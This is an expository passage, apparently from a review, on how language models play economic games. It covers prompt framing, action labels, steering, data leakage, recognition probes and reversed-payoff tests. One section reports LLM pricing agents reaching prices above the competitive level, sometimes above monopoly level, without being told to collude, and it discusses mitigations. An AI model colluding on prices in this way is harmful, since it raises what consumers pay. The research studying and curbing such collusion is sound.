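The risk description presents cooperation as safer but vulnerable and defection as riskier but potentially more rewarding. Within a single round, however, defection is safer, because a defector always gets at least 1 point and a cooperator can get 0. Cooperation is safer only in that it avoids provoking retaliation later. A model that relied on the description might therefore play differently from one that used the payoffs, but this difference would not show that either model is risk-seeking or risk-averse.

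### Telling the model what to want and how to think

A new persona can have a larger effect than a new story. When Bin Tareaf gave the agents a self-interested persona, Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B went from cooperating in every round to never cooperating. This doesn't seem to be an artefact, since the models apparently followed the instruction they were given. The same persona's effect on Llama 3.1 is harder to explain. In the naming game, where nobody gains at another's expense, the model went from never forming a convention to always forming one. Perhaps the persona gave the agents a reason to care about points, and so about matching names.

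An instruction to reason first is harder to classify, because researchers often see it as a neutral way to get better answers. The 99-point drop mentioned earlier occurred in Qwen3-8B, which went from cooperating in every round to almost never cooperating. The model may have used the extra text to compare the payoffs, or the request for step-by-step analysis may have led it to recall the textbook solution. Both explanations predict defection, so this result isn't evidence for one over the other.

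The form of the instruction also matters, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found. They tested four openly downloadable models from 2024, in two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen2.5, by having each play 50 rounds against a copy of itself. The number in a model's name gives its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values it learns in training. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measure how far play is from the equilibrium of a single round. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the distance works out as:

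distance = √(2 × (A's cooperation rate² + B's cooperation rate²))

It is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. The average distances under three instructions were as follows:

| Instruction | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one word | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Think step by step, then answer | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
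| Reason privately if you wish, then answer | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.34 |

When they had to answer in one word, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every run, while the smallest almost always defected. When they thought step by step, the larger models came close to mutual defection. Cooperation was much higher when the models were offered the chance to reason privately, although this also let them think before answering. So even for these four models, the results don't show that reasoning in general leads to defection.

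Some of the averages also fall where almost no individual run did. With private reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B's distance averaged 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.94, which means that most runs ended near 0 or 2.

The prompt also states that mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium, and a model that thinks step by step could repeat this. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested a prompt without the statement, but only with one-word answers, so they haven't ruled out such repetition under the other two instructions.

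### From Cooperate and Defect to Circle and Square

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed familiar features from the prompt in stages to find out what kept the larger models cooperating. The original prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma, called it a classic social dilemma, and mentioned both the equilibrium and that mutual cooperation is better for both players. It also described the model as a rational agent that wants the highest total payoff for itself.

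They first deleted the comment about the solution. They then removed the game's name and presented it as a neutral two-player task. In the next version, they doubled each payoff and added 1, so 5, 3, 1 and 0 became 11, 7, 3 and 1. Finally, they renamed the actions Circle and Square. The table shows the first player's cooperation rate, in per cent, with one-word answers.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
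|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Solution deleted | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Neutral task | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Payoffs rescaled | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

Deleting the solution made little or no difference. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that it changed nothing, which slightly overstates the result, because Qwen2.5-72B's cooperation rate fell to 91%. But that rate varied a good deal over only three to five runs, and at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely word, it still cooperated in every round. The deleted comment also supported both actions, since it gave mutual defection as the equilibrium and mutual cooperation as the better outcome. A prompt that recommended one action might have had a clear effect.

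The smallest model, whose defection had seemed to match game theory best, stopped defecting when the prompt no longer named the game. With the rescaled payoffs, it cooperated in every round, even though defecting still earned more in each one. It had apparently been responding to the description of the game more than to the payoffs.

The larger models kept cooperating through every change until Circle and Square replaced Cooperate and Defect as the action labels. Their cooperation then fell to between 36 and 52%. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B at a temperature of zero, which still cooperated in every round with the new labels, though Lekeas and Stamatopoulos don't discuss this.

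The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that fixed cooperation depended on the familiar words. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the models can already play the equilibrium and that the word "Cooperate" suppresses this ability. If so, neutral labels should have produced steady defection, but cooperation fell only to around one half. The models also showed no general ability to find equilibria in the 48 random games that the same study ran with neutral labels.

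This makes the cooperation an artefact if the claim is that the models derived it from the payoffs. But a label can also help a player who understands the game, because it shows both sides which action is the friendly one. When the actions are called Circle and Square, each player has to work this out from the table and hope that the other does the same. The larger models also did not cooperate blindly, since they soon defected when they played the original game against Llama-3-8B, which defects.

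Cooperating in every round wasn't clearly a mistake either. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measure distance from the equilibrium of a single round, but the models played 50, and the printed prompts mention "many rounds" without specifying which is last. The argument for defecting throughout works backward from a known last round. Without one, two players who answer defection with defection can do well by continuing to cooperate.

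It would help to test another version of the prompt that keeps the neutral labels but adds that both players earn more if both choose Circle than if both choose Square. If cooperation returned, the old labels had probably been supplying useful information. If it did not, the models were more likely responding to the word itself.

### Looking inside the models

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the models' internal processing. A language model passes its prompt through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts a long list of numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for each possible next word. The logit lens technique applies this last step to the list after an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of the word the model would choose if it stopped there.

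In Llama-3-8B, the lens showed Defect as more likely than Cooperate for the first 24 of the 32 layers. The probability of Cooperate, measured against Defect alone, then rose to 95% just before the last layer and dropped to 39% in the last. In Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B it also rose late, to 97% in both, but ended at 82% and 59% respectively. When the actions were called Circle and Square, which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined only in the 8B model, the late rise disappeared. The repeated games had already shown that the labels affect play, and the lens results show that in the 8B model this influence appears late in the processing.

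The lens is much worse at predicting what a model will do. In the four versions of the prompt that kept Cooperate and Defect, the 8B's internal pattern stayed nearly the same while its cooperation rate ranged from 2% to 100%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos claim that the final readings of the three models match their play after step-by-step reasoning, but this claim depends on a misreading of their own scale. They describe Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation when it means full defection. The model with the highest final reading for Cooperate cooperated least. The lens prompts used invented histories and left out the chat formatting of the real games, which may explain part of the mismatch.

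Patterns like these can't show what causes a choice, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also intervened in the 8B model. They compared its internal numbers on contrasting prompts and averaged the differences to get a direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Steering means adding or subtracting some amount of this pattern while the model runs. Without steering, the probability of Cooperate was 39%. Subtracting a moderate amount lowered it to below 1%, and adding a larger amount raised it to 97%, though large additions also made the model's text incoherent.

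A more precise version, called clamping, sets the strength of the pattern to a fixed value in one layer and at one position in the text. Over twenty settings, the probability of Cooperate rose at every step, from 0 to about 93%, and the text stayed fluent. This is the study's strongest evidence that a specific part of the processing can control the choice, and rewording the prompt could not have provided it.

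But the 8B model defected in the original game, so the intervention does not explain why the other three cooperated. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the extraction with new prompts, they got an almost unrelated direction, and clamping it had little effect. In the Stag Hunt, adding the original direction made the model more likely to hunt hare, the safe choice, instead of joining the other player to hunt stag, which gives both players a higher payoff. A direction that represented cooperation in general should have had the opposite effect.

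The late rise also appears in the base version of the 8B, which wasn't trained to follow instructions. There it reaches about 99% and doesn't drop at the end. These measurements come from an earlier, less controlled procedure, but they suggest that the preference for the word "Cooperate" comes from the original training text rather than from later training to be helpful.

### Two prompts for setting prices

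Changing the content can also affect games that don't look like a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its own later use. The agents could not talk to each other.

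Fish and colleagues used two prompts that told the agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. One emphasised avoiding anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged exploration, including aggressive pricing, and pointed out that undercutting the competitor can increase sales. The researchers ran each prompt 21 times and compared the final prices with the competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price.

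Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were considerably higher with the prompt about protecting profitability, and some exceeded what a monopolist would charge. The other prompt's remark about sales seems to have changed which considerations the agents acted on. It can't have worked simply by teaching them something new, because Fish and colleagues found that agents whose prompts lacked the remark already understood that lower prices increase sales.

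The agents' written plans are consistent with this. Agents given the prompt about profitability wrote more often about avoiding a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned finished runs to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plans with text about avoiding a price war, and let it set the price again. The new prices were significantly higher. Like steering, this method intervenes in the process, but it does so by changing text that anyone can read.

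Garra repeated the comparison of the two prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. The prompt about profitability again led to significantly higher prices. The average price was above the competitive level with that prompt but below it with the other, whereas GPT-4's prices were above the competitive level with both.

This sensitivity weakens the claim that language models collude without encouragement, since the result depends on the prompt and the model. It also matters to regulators, because a firm could raise prices through an instruction that looks harmless. Garra added a warning to the prompts, which lowered prices, but some prices stayed above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits worked better, bringing prices under the profitability prompt close to the competitive level. Prices under the two prompts then no longer differed significantly.

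## Testing whether the model recognises the game

Rewriting a prompt shows whether play depends on the text, but not whether the game appeared in the model's training data. The simplest way to check is a recognition probe, a question asked outside the game that tests whether the model can name the game or its known result from the instructions. How to interpret the answer depends on what the model may have learned in training.

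### What can leak

Textbooks, lecture notes and encyclopedias explain the Prisoner's Dilemma and tit for tat, so a model trained on large amounts of text has almost certainly met general game theory. It can then apply a standard solution to any game it recognises, even one with a new story. Using this knowledge still counts as playing the game, as it does for an economics student who defects because of something she learned in a course. But a researcher who claims that a model worked out the equilibrium from the payoffs has to rule out that it recited the answer.

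The instructions for a particular experiment can also leak into training data. A model trained on them may be able to identify the study it is in, and it may have learned rules that the researchers kept from the participants. It has not necessarily learned what the participants did.

If the published human results have leaked into its training data, a model could offer 40% in the ultimatum game, or ask for 17 in the 11–20 game, because those are the figures in the literature.

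Finally, since at least 2023 researchers have published reports of models playing games, and newer models may have been trained on claims that language models tend to cooperate. A model could then imitate this reported behaviour, or use the reports to predict an opponent that is also a model. This possibility is easy to overlook because researchers usually test for knowledge of experiments with people.

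### Asking for the name of the game

In a naming probe, the researcher gives the model the game's instructions in a fresh session and asks which game or experiment they come from. A correct name counts as recognition. The researcher should decide beforehand whether a vaguer answer, such as "a social dilemma", also counts, and should ask several times because answers vary. The probe is pointless if the instructions already contain the game's name, as Ye and colleagues' instructions do.

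In a broader test, reported in *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed five models the instructions from 34 published simulations of social behaviour and asked what each simulation was for. On average, the models were right in 47.6% of cases, and individual models ranged from 38 to 53%. All five identified the aim of a study based on Sugarscape, a classic computer model in which agents compete for sugar, but for several other studies none did. The simulations that met all of the paper's standards typically had large environments and many possible actions, which obscured their purpose. A game with two actions and four payoffs has little detail that could do the same.

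A model can work out what a study is for without remembering it. If a prompt reports that ten others chose A and then asks for the agent's own choice, even a reader who has never heard of conformity experiments could guess the topic. Such a guess can still affect behaviour, so recognition could distort a result even if nothing about the experiment had leaked. Zhou and colleagues compare this to demand characteristics in psychology, where human participants adjust their behaviour to what they think the experimenter wants. The 47.6% measures only how often models could have adjusted their behaviour in this way, not how often they did.

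### Comprehension questions

Fontana and colleagues asked comprehension questions about the rules, the order of past moves and the current state of the game in every round of three 100-round games against an opponent that moved at random. These questions look similar to a recognition probe, but a recognition probe must leave the answer out of the prompt, and their prompt contained everything the model needed to answer.

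A model can therefore pass one test and fail the other. It might follow an unfamiliar game without a mistake, or name the Prisoner's Dilemma but then lose track of the score. Llama 2's early trouble with running totals was an arithmetic failure, which is not evidence of whether the model had read about the game.

Familiar payoffs make it hard to tell whether a model is using the prompt or recalling the game. A model that knows the standard Prisoner's Dilemma could give 5 as the highest payoff in a single round without reading the table. Less common payoffs, such as 11, 7, 3 and 1, make a correct answer better evidence that the model used the prompt.

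### A market with a hidden ceiling

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, combined several probes in one study. They recreated a 2008 experiment by Hommes and colleagues in which six players forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The forecasts themselves determine the price:

price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) ÷ 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. The asset's fundamental value, which is what its future dividends are worth today, is 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60, but it rises if everyone expects it to rise, so a bubble can sustain itself. Bubbles formed in five of the six human groups.

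The players knew the dividend and the interest rate but not the equation. They found out that forecasts could not exceed 1,000 only if they tried to go higher. Hidden rules like these are useful for a recognition probe because a model can't find them in the instructions.

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models in markets made up of six copies of the same model. Each agent wrote a short justification before its forecast, and the researchers searched these texts for words that would suggest knowledge of the experiment, including authors' names, journal titles, "laboratory" and "previous results". They then gave each model the instructions and asked which experiment they came from, what its main result was and how high the price went. The last question revealed that bubbles form. They asked each question five times.

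| Model | Telltale words | Names the experiment | Gives the main result | Gives the height of the bubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | Yes | No |
| The other ten | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI's o3 showed the most signs of leakage. Its six runs produced 1,800 justifications, in which "laboratory" appeared 311 times. Most of the other words that suggested leakage, including "Hommes" and "learning-to-forecast", appeared only once or twice. The justifications that mentioned laboratories were arguments for the forecast that would earn the most, not attempts to copy what people had done.

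A word search can produce false hits. The two phrases found in Gemini 3 Flash's justifications, "previous results" and "Rational Expectations", each appeared fewer than 11 times. The first could refer to earlier prices in the same market, and the second is a standard term in economics. Searching justifications from an invented market would show how often such phrases appear when the model has no experiment to remember.

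The search also misses many signs that a model may know the experiment. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 named the paper and its authors when asked, yet their justifications contained none of the listed words. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price equation, which was not in its instructions and would not be caught by a list of names and phrases. This doesn't prove that it remembered the experiment, since it could have learned similar equations from finance textbooks.

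No model guessed a peak near 1,000, and most guesses were between 100 and 300. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models know the broad idea of the experiment but not the details. They also argue that leakage does not drive the models' main behaviour. How the models played supports this as far as leaked human results are concerned, because only o3 formed bubbles among the five models that could state the main result. The two Gemini models and GPT-5 Mini stayed at or very near 60, and GPT-4.1 fluctuated around it.

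The argument is weaker for general theory. A price of 60 is the textbook answer, so a model that forecasts it may be applying a remembered formula. It would still have to take the dividend and interest rate from the prompt, and for a calculation this short there is little practical difference between remembering the method and working it out.

Knowledge of an experiment can also help a model without making it copy the human result. Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash agent in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that forms bubbles. The Gemini agent first forecast 60, then began to follow the trend. It earned an average of 535.5 points per period, compared with 387.9 for the Qwen agents. The researchers attribute this partly to its knowledge of how the market worked. But GPT-5 Mini could also name the experiment, and in the same position it earned only 320.1 points, while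 the Qwen agents around it earned 405.8. Recognising the experiment was evidently not enough to do well, and without a version of Gemini that lacks this knowledge, we can't tell how much it contributed.

### Completing a text word for word

A completion probe tests whether a model has memorised a particular text. The researcher supplies the first half, asks for the rest and counts a hit if the model reproduces it exactly. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-4o with 10,000 descriptions of US Congressional bills and 10,000 financial headlines. They then repeated it, telling the model to ignore anything that happened after the text's date.

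| Texts | Exact completions | With the instruction to ignore later information |
|---|---|---|
| Bills, 1973–2016 | 344 | 330 |
| Headlines, 2019 | 60 | 73 |

The instruction did not remove the leakage. Ludwig and colleagues say it appeared to make the problem worse for headlines, but a difference of 13 in 10,000 could be chance. The failure is not surprising, because the instruction leaves the model's parameters unchanged and the model presumably has no reliable record of when it learned what. A researcher who tells a model to ignore what it has read about the Prisoner's Dilemma can expect the same difficulty, and also reveals which game the model is playing.

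An exact completion is strong evidence that the model has seen a text when the missing half is long or unusual, but some texts are easy to guess. Ludwig and colleagues quote a description of a bill to redraw the boundary of Crater Lake National Park in Oregon. Someone who had never seen the bill could probably supply the rest of the park's name and its state from the word "Crater". Running the same test on texts published after the model's training would show how many exact completions come from guessing.

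GPT-4o also correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House in 91.2% of cases and the Senate in 92.5%. Ludwig and colleagues attribute this accuracy to leakage, but the completions are better evidence of leakage. Only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so predicting failure every time would have been right in 92.6% and 94.0% of cases.

In game research, a completion probe works well for a specific experiment whose instructions have a fixed wording, such as the 2008 market. It works poorly for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because thousands of authors have described that game in their own words, so there is no single text to complete. Ludwig and colleagues also point out that a model may benefit from having read a text that it can't reproduce.

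### When leakage distorts a prediction

Ludwig and colleagues work out exactly when leakage biases a test of how well a model predicts. What matters is whether the researcher tends to pick texts that the model has already read. For each text, let its status be whether it was in the training data, and let q be the probability of that status. The test is unbiased if the following quantity averages zero over the texts the researcher might pick:

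(q once we know the researcher picked the text ÷ q before we know − 1) × prediction error

Suppose a researcher tests how well a model predicts the results of economic experiments. The model has read 20% of all such experiments but 80% of those in the researcher's sample, because the researcher prefers famous ones. Its predictions are off by 5 points for experiments it has read and by 40 points for the rest. The average error in the study will be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 points, while the average across all experiments is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 40 = 33 points. The bracket equals 3 for experiments the model has read and −0.75 for the others, so the quantity averages 0.2 × 3 × 5 − 0.8 × 0.75 × 40 = −21, which equals 12 − 33.

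The safest remedy for data leakage is to use material that the model can't have read, such as confidential documents or texts published after the developer released a fixed version of the model. A random sample of all published experiments would also work, because the selection doesn't depend on what the model has read. But the result would apply only to published experiments, many of which the model may know, not to new ones.

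Probing a model can itself cause leakage. Ludwig and colleagues note that researchers now warn against sending test material to closed models, whose developers may use it in later training. An unpublished game could then lose its main advantage, which is that it is absent from the training data.

The condition applies only to claims about prediction, so it has no bearing on a plain report of how often one model cooperates.

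### Naming the game in the prompt

The probes so far measure what a model can say about a game, but the model may not use that knowledge when it plays. To test whether recognition predicts behaviour, Bin Tareaf asked his twelve models, outside the game, to name each game from its instructions. Recognition predicted none of the behavioural measures. With twelve models, the comparison could detect only a strong relationship, but it gives no support to the idea that models play a game differently when they recognise it.

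A more direct test is to add the game's name to the prompt and see whether play changes. Bin Tareaf's suite includes this test, but the article's main text does not report the result. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did roughly the reverse by deleting the name, which made a large difference only in their smallest model.

If naming the game makes no difference, the model may not be using what it knows about the game, or it may have already recognised the game, so the name added nothing. A recognition probe on the unnamed version helps distinguish these two cases. If naming the game changes how the model plays, the name may have prompted recall, but it may also have influenced the model in the way the names Wall Street Game and Community Game influenced students.

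A researcher could test whether a model relies on a game's name by calling a Stag Hunt a Prisoner's Dilemma without changing its payoffs. In a Stag Hunt, a player earns more by cooperating with a reliably cooperative partner, so a model that defected against such a partner would be following the name.

### What a hit or a miss is worth

Suppose we think it equally likely that a model plays from recall and that it reasons from the payoffs. A recognition probe should change our minds only if the two kinds of model would answer it differently:

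odds of recall after a hit = odds before × (chance of a hit if it recalls ÷ chance of a hit if it reasons)

If a model would name the game 90% of the time with or without recall, the fraction is 1 and the odds of recall stay the same. The table shows this case and two others, each starting from a 50% probability of recall.

| Names the game if it recalls | Names the game if it reasons | Probability of recall after a hit | Probability of recall after a miss |
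|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 56% | 45% |

The first row is probably close to the truth for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Any capable model can identify the game, just as an economist can, so identifying it doesn't show how the model chooses its moves. Barrie and Törnberg's probe of the naming game has the same limit.

The second row assumes that a model which recalls a game can nearly always name it, so a miss lowers the probability of recall to 20%. There are good reasons to doubt this assumption. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the main result of the market experiment without being able to name the experiment. A model could also pick up a habit of play from many descriptions of a game without connecting it with a particular title. If only half of the recalling models can name the game, as in the third row, a miss is almost no evidence against recall.

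A short probe can also miss knowledge that is there. In the market study, even the models that could give the main result did not do so every time. A model that answers correctly one time in five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five of five independent attempts. The risk grows if a researcher keeps rewording a prompt until the model stops naming the game, because the final wording may be one on which the probe misses the knowledge.

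Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results in the market study and failed every probe. Saxena and colleagues take this to suggest that its resemblance to people does not depend on having read the experiment, but the failed probes alone are weak evidence for that. Changing something and observing the effect on play gives better evidence, which is also the idea behind altered-payoff games. The same study did this by switching off the model's reasoning. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles in all 20 runs with reasoning and in none of the 40 without it, although its parameters, and so whatever it had memorised, were the same. Saxena and colleagues then left reasoning off and told the model to look for accelerating price trends, without mentioning bubbles or the human experiment, and bubbles formed in 52% of runs. Reasoning may also help a model retrieve what it has read, but these results fit better with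 the bubbles coming from how the model extends a price trend.

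## Changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong

A model that can name the ultimatum game may or may not use that knowledge when it plays. Changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong can show whether it does, because a model that plays from memory should then choose worse than one that compares the payoffs.

Changing the payoffs makes a single choice much more informative than an answer to a recognition probe. Suppose a model that recalls the game would make the familiar choice in 90% of altered games, and a model that calculates would make it by mistake in 5%. The familiar choice then multiplies the odds of recall by 90 ÷ 5 = 18. If recall and calculation seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of recall rises from 50% to about 95%. A correct answer to a recognition probe leaves it at 50% if any capable model could name the game.

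If a calculating model made the familiar choice by mistake in 45% of games rather than 5%, the odds of recall would only double. The test therefore depends on separate evidence that the model can read and solve the altered game.

### Four versions of one game

Bin Tareaf runs each of the five games in SILICA in four versions.

| Version | What changes | What a change in play suggests |
|---|---|---|
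| Standard | Nothing | (baseline) |
| New cover story | The story and the action labels | The model relied on the original text |
| New numbers | The surface of the game and the size of the payoffs | The model relied on the text or the well-known figures |
| Reversed payoffs | The payoffs, so that the published human result no longer pays | The model responds to the payoffs |

A new cover story comes with new action labels, so we can't tell from the comparison whether a model recognizes the game or responds to a word such as "Cooperate". The wording also changes when the payoffs do, so it is similarly unclear which of those changes a model is responding to.

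Neither change affects which choice is best. A model that recognizes the game despite the disguise can recall the usual answer and still be right, so good play in these versions doesn't rule out recall. With reversed payoffs, the usual answer loses points. This version works best with the familiar text, because a disguise would remove the cues that prompt recall.

The reversal differs by game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating now earns more whatever the other player does. In the 11–20 game, the bonus goes to the player who asks for more instead of less. Thinking a step further than the opponent then leads towards 20, and it is an equilibrium for both players to request 20. The usual reason for requesting 17, a common human choice, no longer applies. The naming game rewards agents for choosing different names. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points.

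### The ultimatum game, offer by offer

In the standard game, people often reject offers below about 30 of the 100 points, apparently because they find them unfair, even though rejecting earns them nothing. If rejecting earns 40 points instead, a responder who compares the payoffs should refuse any offer below 40, while one who repeats the human pattern will still refuse only offers below about 30.

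| Offer | Compares the offer with 40 | Repeats the human pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Rejects and gains 20 points | Rejects |
| 33 | Rejects and gains 7 points | Accepts |
| 45 | Accepts and gains 5 points | Accepts |

Only offers between about 30 and 40 help tell the two responders apart. Both reject 20 and accept 45.

In the original design, each model played against a copy of itself, so many never received an offer between 30 and 40. In the standard game, eight of the twelve models offered between 47 and 60 points on average, and three offered about 20. When Bin Tareaf checked the reversed game, seven of nine models had never received an offer in that range. The responses of those seven could not show whether they were recalling or calculating, however many games they played.

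He therefore gave every responder the same nine offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points), with twenty games at each, in both the standard and the reversed version. A researcher can then plot how often a model rejects each offer and look for a threshold at which it switches from rejecting to accepting.

### Why an overall rejection rate hides the answer

Very different responders can reject offers at the same rate, so a model's rejection rate alone can't distinguish between them. The table shows what five imaginary responders would do with the nine offers when rejecting pays 40. Accepting an offer of exactly 40 pays the same as rejecting it, and the table counts accepting as correct.

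| Responder | Offers it rejects | Choices that fit the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything below 40 | 67% | 100% |
| Rejects two offers in three at random | 67% | 56% |
| Rejects offers up to 30 | 44% | 78% |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 67% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 33% |

A responder that calculates its payoffs perfectly and one that ignores the offer both reject 67% of offers. A responder that rejects every offer appears even more sensitive to the reward for rejecting, although it would still reject every offer if rejecting paid nothing.

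The share of choices that fit the payoffs is a better measure but can also mislead. Bin Tareaf's rule classes a model as following the payoffs if at least 70% of its choices fit them, and as following the remembered script if at most 30% do. A responder that rejects offers up to 30 and accepts the rest would score 78% and count as following the payoffs, although this is almost exactly the human pattern. On seven of the nine offers, memory and calculation lead to the same choice or the choice makes no difference, and these seven outweigh the other two, 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf also warns that a model can score well by rejecting nearly everything, and reports thresholds instead.

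### Where the twelve models switched

One model, R1-Distill, set its threshold at the correct point for the payoffs. This small model, trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, rejected offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Its choices were consistent with the payoffs 98% of the time, compared with a median of 61% across the models.

For six other models, the next table gives the highest offer each one usually rejected and the points it would lose over the nine offers if it kept strictly to that threshold when rejecting earned 40 points.

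| Model | Threshold, rejecting pays 0 | Threshold, rejecting pays 40 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 | 3 |
| Mistral | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 30 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 | 55 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | None | 85 |

Qwen3-32B is the clearest candidate for recall. It had no rejection threshold in the standard game. When rejecting an offer earned 40 points, it began to reject offers up to 30, the human threshold, but accepted 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 points fewer than rejecting would have.

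Generosity could also explain this pattern. If the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, a responder that accepts 37 gives up 3 points and lets the proposer keep 63. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by changing the reward for rejecting. With a reward of 60, a generous responder would refuse offers well above 30, while one that had memorised the human boundary would still start accepting at about 30.

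Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 rejected too few offers, and too erratically, to have a threshold in the reversed game. Three other models, by elimination Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2, did not change their threshold. Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 rejected nearly every offer, even when rejecting earned them nothing. None of these six models seems to have repeated the human pattern. They appear not to have considered the size of the offer, or at least not consistently.

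Bin Tareaf counts only one of the twelve models as correct, which is slightly harsh. Qwen2.5-7B loses nothing by setting its threshold at 40, because accepting and rejecting an offer of 40 pay the same, but he describes it as moving in the right direction and falling short. He also says that Mistral moved the wrong way. Its threshold did fall when rejecting became more rewarding, but the change from 50 to 45 brought it closer to the right answer. Qwen2.5-14B failed much more clearly, since it began accepting offers of 20 when rejecting them paid twice as much.

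We also can't conclude that most of these models are incapable of the comparison. R1-Distill was the only one trained to reason before answering, and Bin Tareaf switched off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning. All twelve were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The result shows how small models respond when they answer more or less immediately, and the evidence that reasoning helps comes from a single model.

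### Defecting in the last round for no reason

The reversed Prisoner's Dilemma is a weaker test overall because the five models that cooperated in every round of the standard game could score perfectly by cooperating again, regardless of the new payoffs.

The last round is more informative. Defecting there gains points in the standard game, but in the reversed game it loses points in every round, including the last. Qwen3-32B never defected in rounds one to nine of the reversed game, but it defected in 32% of final rounds. Of the ten models that Bin Tareaf could compare, three defected in the last round in this way.

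A model that simply misread the payoff table should make mistakes throughout the game. Defecting only in the final round is what the textbook account of the repeated dilemma predicts, but that account no longer applies once the payoffs are changed. This pattern is good evidence of recall in Qwen3-32B, though only of partial recall, because the model cooperated in the other two thirds of final rounds and its cooperation in the first nine rounds is compatible with any explanation.

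### Changing labels and payoffs separately

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) changed a game's labels and payoffs, first separately and then together. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, all of which now have more capable successors.

Their Prisoner's Dilemma pays 4 points each for mutual cooperation and 2 each for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator 1. The prompt doesn't name the game. To change the incentives, the researchers swapped the 4 and the 6, so that mutual cooperation pays 6 each and a lone defector gets 4. This makes the game a Stag Hunt, in which a player does best by matching the other's choice. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating earns more on average when:

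6p + 1(1 − p) > 4p + 2(1 − p), which means p > 1/3

A player who thinks the other is even moderately likely to cooperate should therefore cooperate too. The label change renamed the actions Stag and Hare.

The next table shows the average points a player earned with the basic prompt over 16 rounds against a copy of the same model. Full cooperation earns 64 points with the original payoffs and 96 with the new ones. Full defection earns 32 with either.

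| Model | Original | New labels | New payoffs | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, Llama 3.3 | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Claude 4 | 49 | 41 | 84 | 72 |
| Claude 4 with thinking | 32 | 33 | 68 | 96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 33 | 44 | 47 |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 53 | 66 | 96 |

Georgousis and colleagues seem to have swapped two of their published tables, and the figures above correct for this. Their results for new labels alone show both players earning 96 points, which is impossible because mutual cooperation gives each player 4 points a round, or 64 over 16 rounds. The swap undermines their conclusion that new labels alone make models much slower to recognise a simple opponent. That opponent always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its results in the Stag Hunt fit a player that chooses at random, which has no pattern to recognise. With the tables switched back, new labels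 had little effect on most models.

The researchers treat the perfect scores of Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 under the new payoffs as a sign of genuine sensitivity to incentives. But these models had cooperated in every round of the original game, and a model that always cooperated would also earn the perfect score of 96. The models soon stopped cooperating with an opponent that always defected, which shows that they responded to the opponent's moves but not that they noticed the change in payoffs.

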